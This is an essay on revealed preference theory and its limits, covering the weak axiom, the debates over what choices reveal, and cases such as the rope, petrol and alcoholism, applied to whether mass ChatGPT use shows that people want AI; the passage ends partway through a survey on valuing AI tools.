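# Does the uptake of AI products show that people want them? Revealed preference and its limits

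## What revealed preference is and what it assumes

Revealed preference is a method economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. If a commuter could take the bus or the train for the same fare and takes the train, an economist infers, without having to ask, that the commuter prefers the train. The other main source of evidence is stated preference, which is what people say they prefer, or say they would do, in a survey or an interview.

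People outside economics also use revealed preference, usually without naming it, and often to make claims about artificial intelligence. They argue that AI must be worth having because a billion people use it. Their evidence is uptake, meaning any observed measure of use, such as accounts, weekly users, purchases, time spent, or tokens (the units of text by which companies count and bill the use of language models). How far uptake supports their conclusion depends on what the method can show and whether its assumptions about the people choosing are true.

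### Samuelson's proposal and the weak axiom

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, in an article called "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour". Earlier economists had explained purchases by utility, the amount of satisfaction they supposed each good gave its buyer, but nobody could measure it. By the 1930s most theorists had replaced it with a ranking of options from better to worse, with no amounts attached. Samuelson thought this didn't go far enough. He argued that without a psychological theory behind it, utility gave only a circular explanation of behaviour (she bought the bread because it had more utility for her, and we know it had more utility because she bought it), and that even the theory of rankings showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to start with restrictions on purchases that an observer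 could check.

According to Econlib's short biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he also had the practical aim of using a consumer's choices to tell whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. So the inference from "chose it" to "is better off with it" has been part of the method from the start.

Samuelson's restriction is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that if you buy one bundle of goods when you could have afforded another, you never buy the other when you could afford the first. Let x be the bundle a person buys at prices p, and let y be a different bundle the same person buys at prices q. The cost of x at prices p is p·x (each price times its quantity, added up). If p·y ≤ p·x, the person could have afforded y but bought x, and economists say the person has directly revealed a preference for x over y. The weak axiom then requires that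 q·x > q·y, which means the person could not have afforded x when they bought y.

Suppose a shopper spends 10 dollars a week on rice and beans. In the first week rice costs 1 dollar a kilo and beans cost 2; in the second week the prices swap. If the shopper buys 4 kilos of rice and 3 of beans in the first week, and 3 of rice and 4 of beans in the second, each basket would have cost 11 dollars in the other week. The shopper never turned down one basket for the other, so the axiom holds. Now suppose the shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans in the first week, and 4 of rice and 2 of beans in the second. Each basket would have cost only 8 dollars in the other week. The shopper has now chosen each basket when the other was available for 2 dollars less, and no single ranking of the baskets is consistent with both choices.

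| Basket (rice, beans) | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 10, bought | 11 |
| (3, 4) | 11 | 10, bought |
| (2, 4) | 10, bought | 8 |
| (4, 2) | 8 | 10, bought |

The consistent shopper's choices don't show which of the two baskets the shopper prefers, because neither was affordable when the shopper bought the other. Violating the axiom takes two conflicting purchases, so signing up for a product once doesn't test whether someone's choices are consistent.

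### From a test to a utility function

With three or more goods, a shopper's choices can satisfy the weak axiom in every pair of purchases and still rank the goods in a loop. Suppose a shopper has 3 dollars a day for fruit. On Monday an apple costs 3 dollars, a pear 2 and a plum 4, and they buy the apple over the pear. On Tuesday the pear costs 3, the plum 2 and the apple 4, and they buy the pear over the plum. On Wednesday the plum costs 3, the apple 2 and the pear 4, and they buy the plum over the apple. No two of these purchases conflict, yet together they put apple above pear, pear above plum and plum above apple. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to exclude loops of any length. The philosopher Lukas Beck explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) that this result made revealed preference theory equivalent to the older utility theory in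 what it implied about demand. A shopper who satisfies the stronger axiom buys exactly as someone maximising a utility function would. The programme Samuelson had started in order to get rid of utility thus ended up supplying the tools for reconstructing it.

Sydney Afriat made those tools usable on real records, which are always finite. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when one can find a number u for each purchase, and a positive weight λ for each purchase, such that for every pair i and j

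u_i − u_j ≤ λ_j · [p_j·x_i − p_j·x_j].

The bracket is the extra amount that bundle i would have cost on the day the shopper bought bundle j. For the inconsistent rice-and-beans shopper it is −2 in both directions, so each basket's utility would have to be lower than the other's, which is impossible. For the consistent shopper it is +1 in both directions, and the inequalities hold with the two utilities equal or with either one slightly higher, so the choices still don't show which basket the shopper prefers. In 1982 Hal Varian gave the underlying condition its present name, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. It differs from Houthakker's mainly in allowing ties, and economists can check it directly on household budgets without first guessing a formula for demand.

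This mathematics does not require that anyone actually maximises anything. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson drew a comparison with Galileo's ball, which rolls down an inclined plane "as if to minimize" a certain integral. Physicists can use this description to predict the ball's path without concluding that the ball wants to reach the bottom.

### Three claims that often pass for one

People who appeal to revealed preference may be claiming that a person's choices are consistent, that the choices show what the person prefers, or that the choices show what is good for the person. Most problems arise when someone establishes that choices are consistent and then asserts the stronger claim about welfare.

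Testing whether a person's choices are consistent requires only enough data on their purchases and the prices they faced. But consistency rules out very little. Someone with a fault in how they make decisions might reliably pick whichever option will make them least happy. Their choices would pass every test from Samuelson's to Varian's, and an economist could easily construct a utility function for them, but it would assign higher utility to options that make them less happy.

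Showing that someone preferred a product takes more evidence than showing that they bought it. A choice shows a preference only relative to the options the person turned down, and purchase records seldom include those.

Some economists define welfare in terms of choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008) that an option is better for someone if and only if they would choose it given the opportunity. In their words, "welfare is defined to be synonymous with choice behavior" (quoted in Schipper, *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, 2009). Others treat the link between choice and welfare as an assumption. Dalton and Ghosal, in a paper on behavioural economics, write that standard practice is to assume that the preferences a person reveals are identical to those that represent the person's best interests.

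Schipper's objection to the definition is a thought experiment about a black box. The box selects x when offered x or y, so by Gul and Pesendorfer's definition x is better for it and its welfare has gone up. If somebody then opened the box and found a machine, most economists would withdraw the conclusion at once, but their reason would be something other than a choice. Watching the box for longer would not help, because one can build a machine that makes any pattern of choices among finitely many options. The example is a bit silly, as Schipper more or less admits, but it shows that choice data do not settle whose welfare counts, or whether there is any welfare to count, so an economist who wants a conclusion about welfare needs a premise from elsewhere.

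That premise can fail even for a well-informed adult buying for themselves. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) studies cases in which choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. A person may pick the best available option and still be worse off for having had to choose. Because the choice shows only how the person ranks the options, not whether they would have been better off without having to choose, the paper supplements choice data with measures of how people feel.

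### Pattern of behaviour or state of mind

Economists and philosophers also disagree about what the word "preference" refers to, and the answer affects how much anyone can conclude from a choice.

On one reading, a preference is only a summary of behaviour. "Ana prefers the train" means that she takes it, or would take it, when the bus is also available. Gul and Pesendorfer are the best-known defenders of a strict version of this view. In a passage reproduced on Noahpinion (2015), the economist Noah Smith's blog, they point out that economic data consist of choices, and that no physiological examination could reveal a person's aversion to risk, which shows only in what the person does. In their view, a theory drawn from psychology adds nothing unless it predicts new behaviour, in which case economists can test it against behaviour.

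The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the opposite reading. He holds that a preference is a mental ranking of the options that takes in everything the person considers relevant, and that it leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. Beck gives two arguments for this view. The first is that if a preference is just a choice, it cannot explain the choice. "She chose the vegetarian dish because she prefers it" would mean only "she chose it because she chose it". The second, which matters more for products that people may misunderstand, is that a choice can rest on a false belief. If Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, an observer who goes by behaviour alone will conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful and will wrongly expect Sam to eat it that way again.

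Johanna Thoma, also a philosopher, gives probably the most careful defence of the behavioural reading against this argument. In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma concedes that economists cannot do without beliefs altogether, but places them in the description of the options. Sam chose wasabi believing it was avocado cream, so the economist should describe the choice as one of avocado cream over nothing. The description of an option should fit the chooser's beliefs about it and include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. With the options described this way, a preference can again be a pattern in choices, with no theory of motives. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) adds a reason for working in this order. Economists can first find the pattern (which features of a bundle make people likelier to buy it) and then ask which states of mind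 best explain it. The answer will often be a partial like or dislike of one feature rather than a ranking of everything.

Beck is not convinced. If a feature belongs in the description only when it would change the choice, Beck argues, the obvious reason is that the person cares about it. The economist has then used information about preferences to describe the options, without calling it that. This objection seems right, although an economist who wants only to predict next month's sales can ignore it.

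The dispute matters less for judging a product than its intensity suggests, because both camps now agree that the observer needs to know what the chooser believed. Hausman treats belief as a separate factor alongside preference, while Thoma includes it in the description of the option. On either view, people choose from a perceived menu, which consists of the options they believe they can choose, with the properties they believe these have. This can differ from the menu, which consists of the options they could in fact choose.

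The behavioural reading also has a limit that its more casual users tend to ignore. If "people prefer this chatbot" means only that people use it when they could do something else, the claim is quite safe, but it restates the usage figures. Concluding that the chatbot is worth having requires a claim about the rankings in people's heads or about their welfare, and so brings back the assumptions that the behavioural reading was meant to avoid.

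### What has to be true of the chooser and the choice

Five conditions do most of the work in getting from a choice to a preference, or from a choice to the chooser's good.

- The observer knows the menu. Taking x shows that x ranked at least as high as the other things on offer, and if the observer is wrong about what those were, the comparison is with the wrong thing. Choosing a product over a worse version of it is very different evidence from choosing it over doing without.
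- The chooser's beliefs about the options are true, at least where they matter to the choice. Otherwise the choice shows a preference for the thing as the chooser imagined it, and if somebody else planted the false belief, the choice may show very little about the thing itself.
- The chooser is the person whom the choice affects. When a manager buys software for a department, the purchase is evidence about the manager's preferences. The staff have revealed nothing, and whether the software is good for them is a separate matter.
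- The chooser can refuse at tolerable cost. If refusing means losing something important, accepting shows only that the person liked the option better than the loss.
- The ranking is stable. An economist who combines Monday's choice with Friday's, or predicts next year's from this year's, assumes that the person's tastes stayed put. The inconsistent rice-and-beans shopper may have been confused, or may simply have gone off beans.

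The claim that a choice shows what someone prefers depends most on which options were available, whether the person had true beliefs about them, and whether they could refuse. If the observer uses more than one choice, the person's preferences must also be stable. The claim that the choice is good for the person requires all of this, and also that the person bears the consequences and ranks highest what is good for them. That last assumption is often reasonable for lunch but less so for cigarettes.

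Real choices never meet the conditions perfectly, and they don't need to. No shopper knows everything about a loaf of bread. A failure matters if it is large and one-sided enough to explain the choice even if the person lacked the preference. A count of weekly users doesn't show whether this is the case. That requires separate evidence about what alternatives the users had, what they believed, and what they would have lost by refusing.

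Where the conditions do hold, economists can estimate how much people value a product in money, as well as how they rank it against alternatives. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to obtain something. Willingness to accept is the least they would take as compensation for giving it up. Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it, so someone who pays 20 dollars a month for a subscription but would have paid up to 50 has a surplus of 30. The purchase alone shows only that they would pay at least 20, and the use of a free product shows only that the user values it at more than the time and trouble it takes. Willingness to pay and willingness to accept can also differ. Income limits what a person can pay but not what they might demand for giving something up, so the two figures can be far apart for a poor person who depends on a product.

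### Why economists trust choices over words, and when they should not

Revealed preference depends on many conditions, but economists have long been wary of the seemingly simpler alternative of asking people what they want. Survey respondents, unlike buyers, don't lose money if they get it wrong. They may also give answers that make them look good, and some of what they want is hard to put into words.

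Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, directly test the difficulty of putting preferences into words. They start from the problem of instructing an AI agent, a program that acts on a person's behalf. A traveller might tell the agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and get a ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out had it come to mind. Ellis and Huang ask whether the agent would do better if it ignored the instructions and looked at the traveller's past choices.

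The two economists, both at Monash University, recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267 of them. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with the odds and prizes displayed. They then had at least a minute to write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, with their 13 choices still in view. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each subject, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to predict these new choices. One agent received the subject's first 13 choices and the other received the prompt. Money was at stake throughout, since a subject's bonus could depend on a lottery that one of the agents had picked.

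The agent that saw the subject's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and the agent that read the subject's prompt predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the subject got 65% right, so the prompt added about six points and the choices about nine. Seeing just two earlier choices worked as well as reading the prompt if they came from the harder problems. With two choices from easy problems, where nearly everybody picks the same lottery, the agent got only 68%. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write the prompt from the subject's 13 choices, the score rose to 73%, which was not statistically different from the score with the choices. So good prompts were possible, but the subjects had trouble writing them.

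The agent that saw people's choices had its largest advantage over the agent that read their prompts among people whose preferences are hard to describe. For example, many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities cut to a quarter, and expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, implies that this cut should not change which option they prefer. Three-quarters of the subjects showed at least one reversal of this general kind. Each further reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of about four points for the agent that read the prompt and under three points for the agent that saw choices. When asked to hand their decisions to one agent or the other, subjects did not do reliably better than chance. Of those for whom it made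 a difference, 56% picked the better agent.

This is decent evidence that people's choices contain information that their words leave out, and the main results held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with another model, GPT-5.4. But it supports less than a slogan like "watch what they do" suggests. Choices did better for 46% of subjects, prompts did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The laboratory also provided most of the conditions that ordinary markets don't guarantee: subjects saw both options, had accurate odds for each, and won or lost their own money. The experiment scored each source by how well it predicted further choices, which somewhat favors past choices and cannot show whether either source is the better guide to what is good for the person. Ellis and Huang leave for later work the cases where the two sources might diverge, such as when people give in to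 the present moment or say what is socially desirable.

Those cases are common once the stakes are higher than the price of a lottery ticket. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) study how people trade income against a longer life, and argue that methods based on revealed preference are not automatically superior here. The usual method infers how much workers value their safety from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. But dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the wage compensates for the danger. The people who take these jobs are not typical, and the method assumes that they can judge small changes in the risk of death, which behavioural evidence suggests people do badly. Lapses of self-control and attention also distort what choices reveal, as when a driver who considers life priceless does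 not fasten the seat belt.

So Abdel Haq and colleagues returned to asking people directly. They showed a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of complete life stories, with incomes and ages at death that varied at random, and asked which life they would prefer. This gave the researchers controlled variation, which the labour market lacks, and respondents didn't have to reason about tiny probabilities. Two respondents who saw the same pair of lives agreed only 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of that disagreement is noise, and some reflects real differences in what people want from a life.

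## Ordinary choices from which naive inference draws absurd conclusions

When a condition for revealed preference fails, inferring what people prefer from what they choose can lead to badly wrong conclusions, even in situations that everyone understands.

### A million dollars for a rope

The psychologist Tom Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* retells a story from Tom Slee's book *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart* (2006) about two friends walking in remote country. One falls down a deep well, where nobody else will find them, and the other offers to throw down a rope for $1,000,000. The friend in the well pays. A naive observer who assumes that people want whatever they choose would conclude that the friend wanted to spend a million dollars on a rope.

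The observer is wrong about which options the friend had. The friend could either pay a million dollars for the rope or die, so the payment shows that they preferred losing the money to dying. As Stafford points out, they would rather have had the rope for nothing, or not have fallen in at all.

Measuring the choice in money doesn't fix this. If the friend would have paid up to 3 million dollars for the rope, their consumer surplus is 2 million, which may make it the best purchase of their life. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares buying the rope with dying. The other walker could have given them the rope and lost almost nothing, and compared with that, the friend is a million dollars worse off.

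A robbery victim who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is also picking the better of two options, but nobody concludes that the victim wanted to give the wallet away. The robber made the victim worse off by removing the option of walking home with the wallet, whereas the rope seller, however nasty, made the buyer better off by adding an option for someone who otherwise had none. Both victims accepted an offer, so an observer can tell whether it helped them only by knowing what they could have done before it was made.

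The same mistake can make people seem to want less than they do. In an anecdote that Stafford repeats, an economist and a friend walk past a sports car dealership, and the friend says they would really like one. "No you wouldn't," says the economist, who reasons that otherwise the friend would have bought one. But the friend meant that they would like one if they had the spare cash.

### Petrol taken for gin

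In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines someone who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that they believe is gin. If they mix it with tonic and drink it, the naive observer concludes that they like petrol. They chose freely, and may have had real gin in the next cupboard, but as with Sam and the wasabi, the choice rested on a false belief.

Williams says this person has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, although they think they do and are acting rationally given their false belief. On his account, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if they are wrong that the act would satisfy it. The desire to drink what is in this bottle depends on a false belief about the contents. The desire for gin doesn't depend on that belief, but drinking petrol won't satisfy it.

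The person poured the drink because they wanted gin and thought the bottle held gin. The explanation would be the same if it really did, and someone watching them pour could not tell from their behaviour whether they were right.

People can also be unaware of reasons they have. Williams allows that someone may not know a fact that would lead them to act differently, given what they already want. So a person who doesn't choose an option they have never heard of has not rejected it. People can also want something because they haven't properly imagined what having it would be like, and stop wanting it once they do.

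Even people whose beliefs are true may buy what they don't want. Slee's book, again in Stafford's retelling, uses an example from the economist George Akerlof. Some used cars are reliable ("peaches") and some have hidden defects ("lemons"), and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers would pay up to 14,000 dollars for a peach and 10,000 for a lemon, and sellers won't accept less. A buyer who thinks the odds are even might offer 12,000. No owner of a peach will accept that, so any car on sale at that price must be a lemon. A buyer who works this out offers 10,000 and gets a lemon. Sales records would show the public buying only lemons, although every buyer wanted a peach and was willing to pay for one. The buyers made no mistake, but they had no way to tell which cars were peaches.

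### Is alcoholism a taste for alcohol?

Alcoholics know what they are drinking, and usually nobody is forcing them to drink. If they keep drinking as they lose their jobs and families, the naive inference is that they prefer drinking to both. A serious economist has defended something close to this conclusion.

*The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) uses consumer theory's distinction between preferences, which are what people want, and constraints, which limit what they can do. Physical illness tightens the constraints, so a paralysed person can't walk. Bryan Caplan argues, following the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, that most mental illness changes only what people want. In his view, alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety. Few people share or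 approve of these preferences, which can greatly affect a person's life, but they satisfy the axioms of choice theory.

For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test", which asks whether incentives alone could change the behaviour. A gun to the head won't make a paralysed man walk, but if it makes an alcoholic stop drinking, the alcoholic was able to stop all along. Caplan cites evidence that milder incentives work too, since people buy fewer hard drugs when the price rises and many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will quit for a moderate payment. As for alcoholics who say they want to change, Caplan notes that expressing regret is a good way to avoid punishment.

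Caplan also worries, reasonably, that if observers can dismiss a choice as sick whenever they find it strange, they can dismiss anything they dislike. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental illnesses in 1973. According to Caplan, the medical evidence had not changed, but psychiatrists' moral judgment had, or at least their willingness to express it.

In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies by comparing two people. Alice, who has depression and ADHD, often calls in sick, can't concentrate at work and spends her evenings in bed. Bob, a normally energetic executive, is doing the same this week because he has the flu. Both would like to be up and working, yet Caplan attributes Alice's behaviour to her preferences and Bob's to a constraint. Alexander also describes an alcoholic who goes to Alcoholics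 Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges after a terrible day, attempts suicide out of shame and then returns to the meetings. It is hard to explain all this as an attempt to cover up a simple liking for drink.

In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan disagrees, answering that flu reduces what people can do as well as what they feel like doing. He argues that few cases are unclear, and that wishing for different preferences doesn't make the existing ones a disease. He bets that most gay teenagers would take a pill to remove their attraction to their own sex, and asks whether that would show they are sick. He also doubts that many people are divided against themselves, because if they were, stickK.com, a website where users stake money on keeping their resolutions, would be a technology giant.

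Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, then applied Caplan's test to migraine. A person with a migraine lies in a dark room and moans. They would go to a loud, bright party if someone held a gun to their head, so by Caplan's test a migraine is a preference for dark rooms and moaning. Caplan could object that this leaves out the pain, but if pain counts, then sadness and craving should count too.

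Alexander proposes separating "goals", which are preferences people are glad to have, from "urges", which they would rather not have. Suppose Alice's wish to attend her child's wedding has a strength of 100, and her urge to stay in a dark room with a migraine has a strength of 200. She misses the wedding and is miserable about it. If someone threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death, with a strength of 9,999, would make her go, and she would be miserable at the wedding instead. Alexander admits that the distinction does not define disease, since a person of normal weight who wants to be thinner also has an unwelcome urge to eat. The distinction also does not settle which goals to favor when a person's goals change during the day. In *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, the economist Arnold Kling describes someone who wakes up with a hangover determined never to get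 drunk again, but by evening would rather have another drink. Kling sees no simple answer to whether that person should seek treatment, or whether anyone else should push them towards it.

Caplan's test has the same problem as the robbery. The gun replaces the alcoholic's choice between drinking and putting up with the craving with a choice between staying sober and being shot. Their choice shows that they could stay sober, but not how hard it was. Alexander, in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, imagines a demon with a dimmer switch for the nerves in someone's legs. At 25% power the person can walk a short way, in agony, to save their life, and at 24% they can't. By the gun test, they merely prefer not to walk at 25% and are unable to walk at 24%, although their condition has hardly changed.

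The test also covers only one moment. Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, argues that Caplan relies on a "Law of Revealed Desire", according to which people's intentional actions always reveal their strongest motive. This law fails if people have a limited capacity to hold back their urges. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have a hundred urges a day to wash their hands. They can resist any one of them, but resisting is unpleasant and uses the same mental resources as planning and solving problems, so over months their control predictably slips. This is probably the best answer to Caplan, because Sripada accepts that the gun would work and still explains why the person washes their hands.

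Caplan's evidence shows that heavy drinkers respond to incentives, which counts against the claim that they have no control at all. It doesn't show that drinking is what they want most, since going to three years of meetings is also a choice. An observer who treats the binge as the real preference and the meetings as an excuse, or the reverse, needs some reason beyond the choices themselves.

### Why everyone can choose a result that nobody wants

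In 2005 Ron Galloway, who had directed a film defending Wal-Mart, told CNN that "138 million people vote with their feet to go to Wal-Mart". He said that if the company were doing something really wrong, Americans would work it out and stop going. In *Voting With Their Feet?*, Slee (2005) quotes this as an example of how Wal-Mart's supporters answer the complaint that its edge-of-town stores damage city centres, which is to say that people who minded would shop elsewhere.

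Suppose a town has 1,000 households, and each would save 300 dollars a year by switching from the shops in the centre to a big store outside town. A lively centre is worth 500 dollars a year to each household, and every household that switches reduces that value by 50 cents for everyone. Each household switches, because it saves 300 dollars and loses only 50 cents by doing so. Together they destroy the centre, and each ends up 200 dollars a year worse off. A naive observer would conclude that the town preferred the big store to its centre, even though each household could choose only where to do its own shopping, not whether the town kept its centre.

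If a lively centre is worth only 100 dollars a year to each household, every switch costs everyone 10 cents. All 1,000 households still switch, and each ends up 200 dollars better off. The sales figures are the same in both versions, so no one can tell from them whether the town is better or worse off.

This arithmetic shows that such a trap is possible, not that Wal-Mart is one. The economist Alex Tabarrok criticised Slee's book, and Stafford takes his main complaint to be that it leaves out much of what economists know about markets, including ways of avoiding these results. That seems fair. Whether a particular town is in a trap depends on how much its residents value its centre. Somebody has to measure that, as economists have begun to do for some products.

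Shoppers may also leave other people to pay part of the cost. Slee (2006) argues in *The Wal-Mart Bargain* that Wal-Mart keeps its prices low partly by getting subsidies from cities and by paying so little that employees in many states rely on government programmes for health care and food. We cannot tell from a shopper's decision to buy there whether taxpayers and employees like the arrangement.

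### Social rules, commitments and sour grapes

The households in the first town could avoid this outcome by agreeing to keep shopping in the centre. An observer who saw only their purchases would then conclude, again wrongly, that each household preferred the more expensive shops.

The economist Amartya Sen made a criticism of this kind in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If both follow a code of silence, they act as if each cared about the other's sentence, though each may care only about their own.

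In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen broadened the criticism. People sometimes act from commitment, by which Sen means choosing something they believe will leave them worse off than another available option. Someone might give up a well-paid job because they think the work is wrong, without expecting to be any happier. A passage quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) describes choice as possibly "a compromise among a variety of considerations", with personal welfare only one of them. So a person can know all the facts, be free to refuse, and still choose something that isn't best for them. Habit can also separate choices from preferences, as when someone buys the same brand for ten years without comparing it with others.

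Social rules can even make sensible people look inconsistent. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* recounts Sen's example of a guest who leaves the last apple on the table out of politeness, but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest could have taken an apple or gone without in both cases, but chose differently. This violates the weak axiom, yet there is nothing wrong with the guest's reasoning. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's goals or the norms they follow.

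The options people have can also change what they want. The philosopher Jon Elster explored these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after Aesop's fable about a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Pigou’s “Old” Welfare Economics, Hicks’s Farewell to Welfarism*, Suzumura uses Elster's fox to argue against judging wellbeing by whether people get what they prefer. By that standard, keeping the grapes out of reach does the fox no harm, because it no longer wants them. Finding out whether the fox has really lost its taste for grapes would require putting them within reach.

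### Does describing the choice correctly solve the problem?

A defender of revealed preference can answer that all these absurdities come from careless use. The friend in the well chose survival over a million dollars, not an expensive rope over a cheap one. The drinker chose what they thought was gin. Each household chose a cheaper shop, given what the other households were doing. Described this way, none of these choices is strange, and each reveals a preference.

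In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, the economist Murray Rothbard argues that an observer can deduce a person's desire from their action because human action, unlike the movement of the objects that physicists study, is always motivated by some desire. Rothbard applies this only to the moment of acting and rejects Samuelson's assumption that tastes stay the same between purchases. Kling's drinker can therefore prefer sobriety in the morning and another drink in the evening without contradiction. But this also means that an observer can't infer from the evening's drink what the drinker will want tomorrow, or whether the drink was good for them.

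The defender's answer works for the well, the robbery, the petrol and the shops, but it is less convincing for the apple. The defender can say that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, so the guest was consistent. But any two occasions differ in some way, and if the observer can always treat the difference as creating a new option, no choices will ever conflict and the weak axiom will rule nothing out. Thoma's rule that a feature belongs in the description only if it would change the choice helps somewhat, but to use it the observer has to know that the guest was being polite and had not simply lost interest in apples.

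The defender can also say that the person with a migraine prefers a dark room to a bright room and a terrible headache, which is sensible. But this description includes the pain, which the gun test left out. If we describe the alcoholic's choice with the same care, they may be choosing a drink over an evening of craving, which is very different from preferring alcohol to their family.

Adaptive preferences are the hardest case for the defender of revealed preference. The fox in the fable falsely believes the grapes are sour, but a person who has simply stopped wanting what they can't have may have no false beliefs. An observer may know exactly what options that person has now, but lacks the history of how their options shaped what they want.

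Careful description saves the theory in most of these cases, but only because the observer knows things the choice alone doesn't show, such as that the buyer was in a well, that the bottle held petrol, or how much people valued the town centre. Uptake figures don't contain this information. A sales record of one rope sold for 1,000,000 dollars would look the same if the buyer collected ropes. Galloway's 138 million may include people who love Wal-Mart and people who miss the shops it replaced, and the total would be the same whatever the mix.

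## ChatGPT: what mass voluntary use shows

ChatGPT is one of the best cases for inferring from uptake that people want an AI product. Most people who use it do so by choice. They could use a rival chatbot or a search engine instead, often for free, and they can stop at any time. When someone asks it for a recipe or for help with a letter, that person mostly bears the consequences. Some employees and students are under pressure to use it, but that pressure is unlikely to explain a billion users. The most doubtful condition for inferring a preference from these choices is that users have true beliefs about what ChatGPT does for them.

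### How many people use it, and how many pay

In early December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). By those figures, roughly one person in seven worldwide uses ChatGPT every week, and about one user in twelve pays for it.

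Counting business users at both dates, the number of subscribers has grown by about 70% since February, to 100 million, which is very fast for nine months. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported more than 50 million subscribers in February and counted another 9 million paying business users separately, so the number seems to have doubled if they are left out. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 100 million are individuals, which matters because employers, not employees, choose business subscriptions.

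People also seem to use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which covers free and paid individual plans, reports that people use it more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Some of this may be because people who find a product useless tend to drop out of the figures, but the pattern still isn't what one would expect from a fad.

### Could a billion people be wrong about a tool they use every week?

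The blogger Andy Masley, in *My "Are you presuming most people are stupid?" test*, uses figures like these to argue against people who call chatbots useless. When Masley wrote the post, about 10% of the world used chatbots every week. If chatbots were useless, Masley argues, all these people would have to be too stupid to notice that a tool they use every week gives them nothing. Masley accepts that people are often ignorant about distant or abstract matters (only half of Americans can name the three branches of their government). But Masley thinks people are generally sensible about their own lives and the things they deal with every day, and dismisses any claim that implies otherwise.

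The strongest evidence that people want ChatGPT is that they keep using it. Anyone might try a useless product once, out of curiosity or because their friends were talking about it, but someone who got nothing from ChatGPT would have little reason to open it for the fiftieth time. Weekly use is therefore much better evidence than the number of accounts.

Masley takes this use as evidence only that AI is useful, which a person can accept while thinking that AI is bad on balance. Masley compares it to TikTok, which may be bad for people but gives them fun and the occasional interesting fact. By that standard, a product is useful if its users get anything out of it, so people can want a useful product that harms them. Masley says that students who have a chatbot write their essays know they are giving up learning to save time, and calls this kind of cheating a gigantic crisis in education. The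 argument also leaves out people who don't use chatbots but have to live with the effects.

Some of Masley's readers doubted that users see these trade-offs clearly. One commented that people are good at fooling themselves, and that those who enjoy using AI have a motive to ignore what they lose by it. Another, who works with AI in education, doubted that most students realise how little they learn from pasting in a chatbot's text, and pointed out that knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing its size. This second objection seems to me the better one. A student may know that using a chatbot reduces how much they learn and still badly underestimate the loss.

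A billion users also provide less evidence about a product than they seem to, because their judgments are not independent. If something leads people to overrate chatbots, such as fluent answers looking correct or work feeling easier with help, it will mislead most users in the same direction, and adding more users won't make the mistake less likely.

### What Americans would take to give up AI for a month

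Even if every user gets something from ChatGPT, the number of users doesn't show how much they value it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure this for the United States. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 adults who had used generative AI at least once or twice, and kept 1,908 after cleaning the data. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used quotas to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity.

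They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. The survey software picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The question measures willingness to accept, since the respondents already have the tools.

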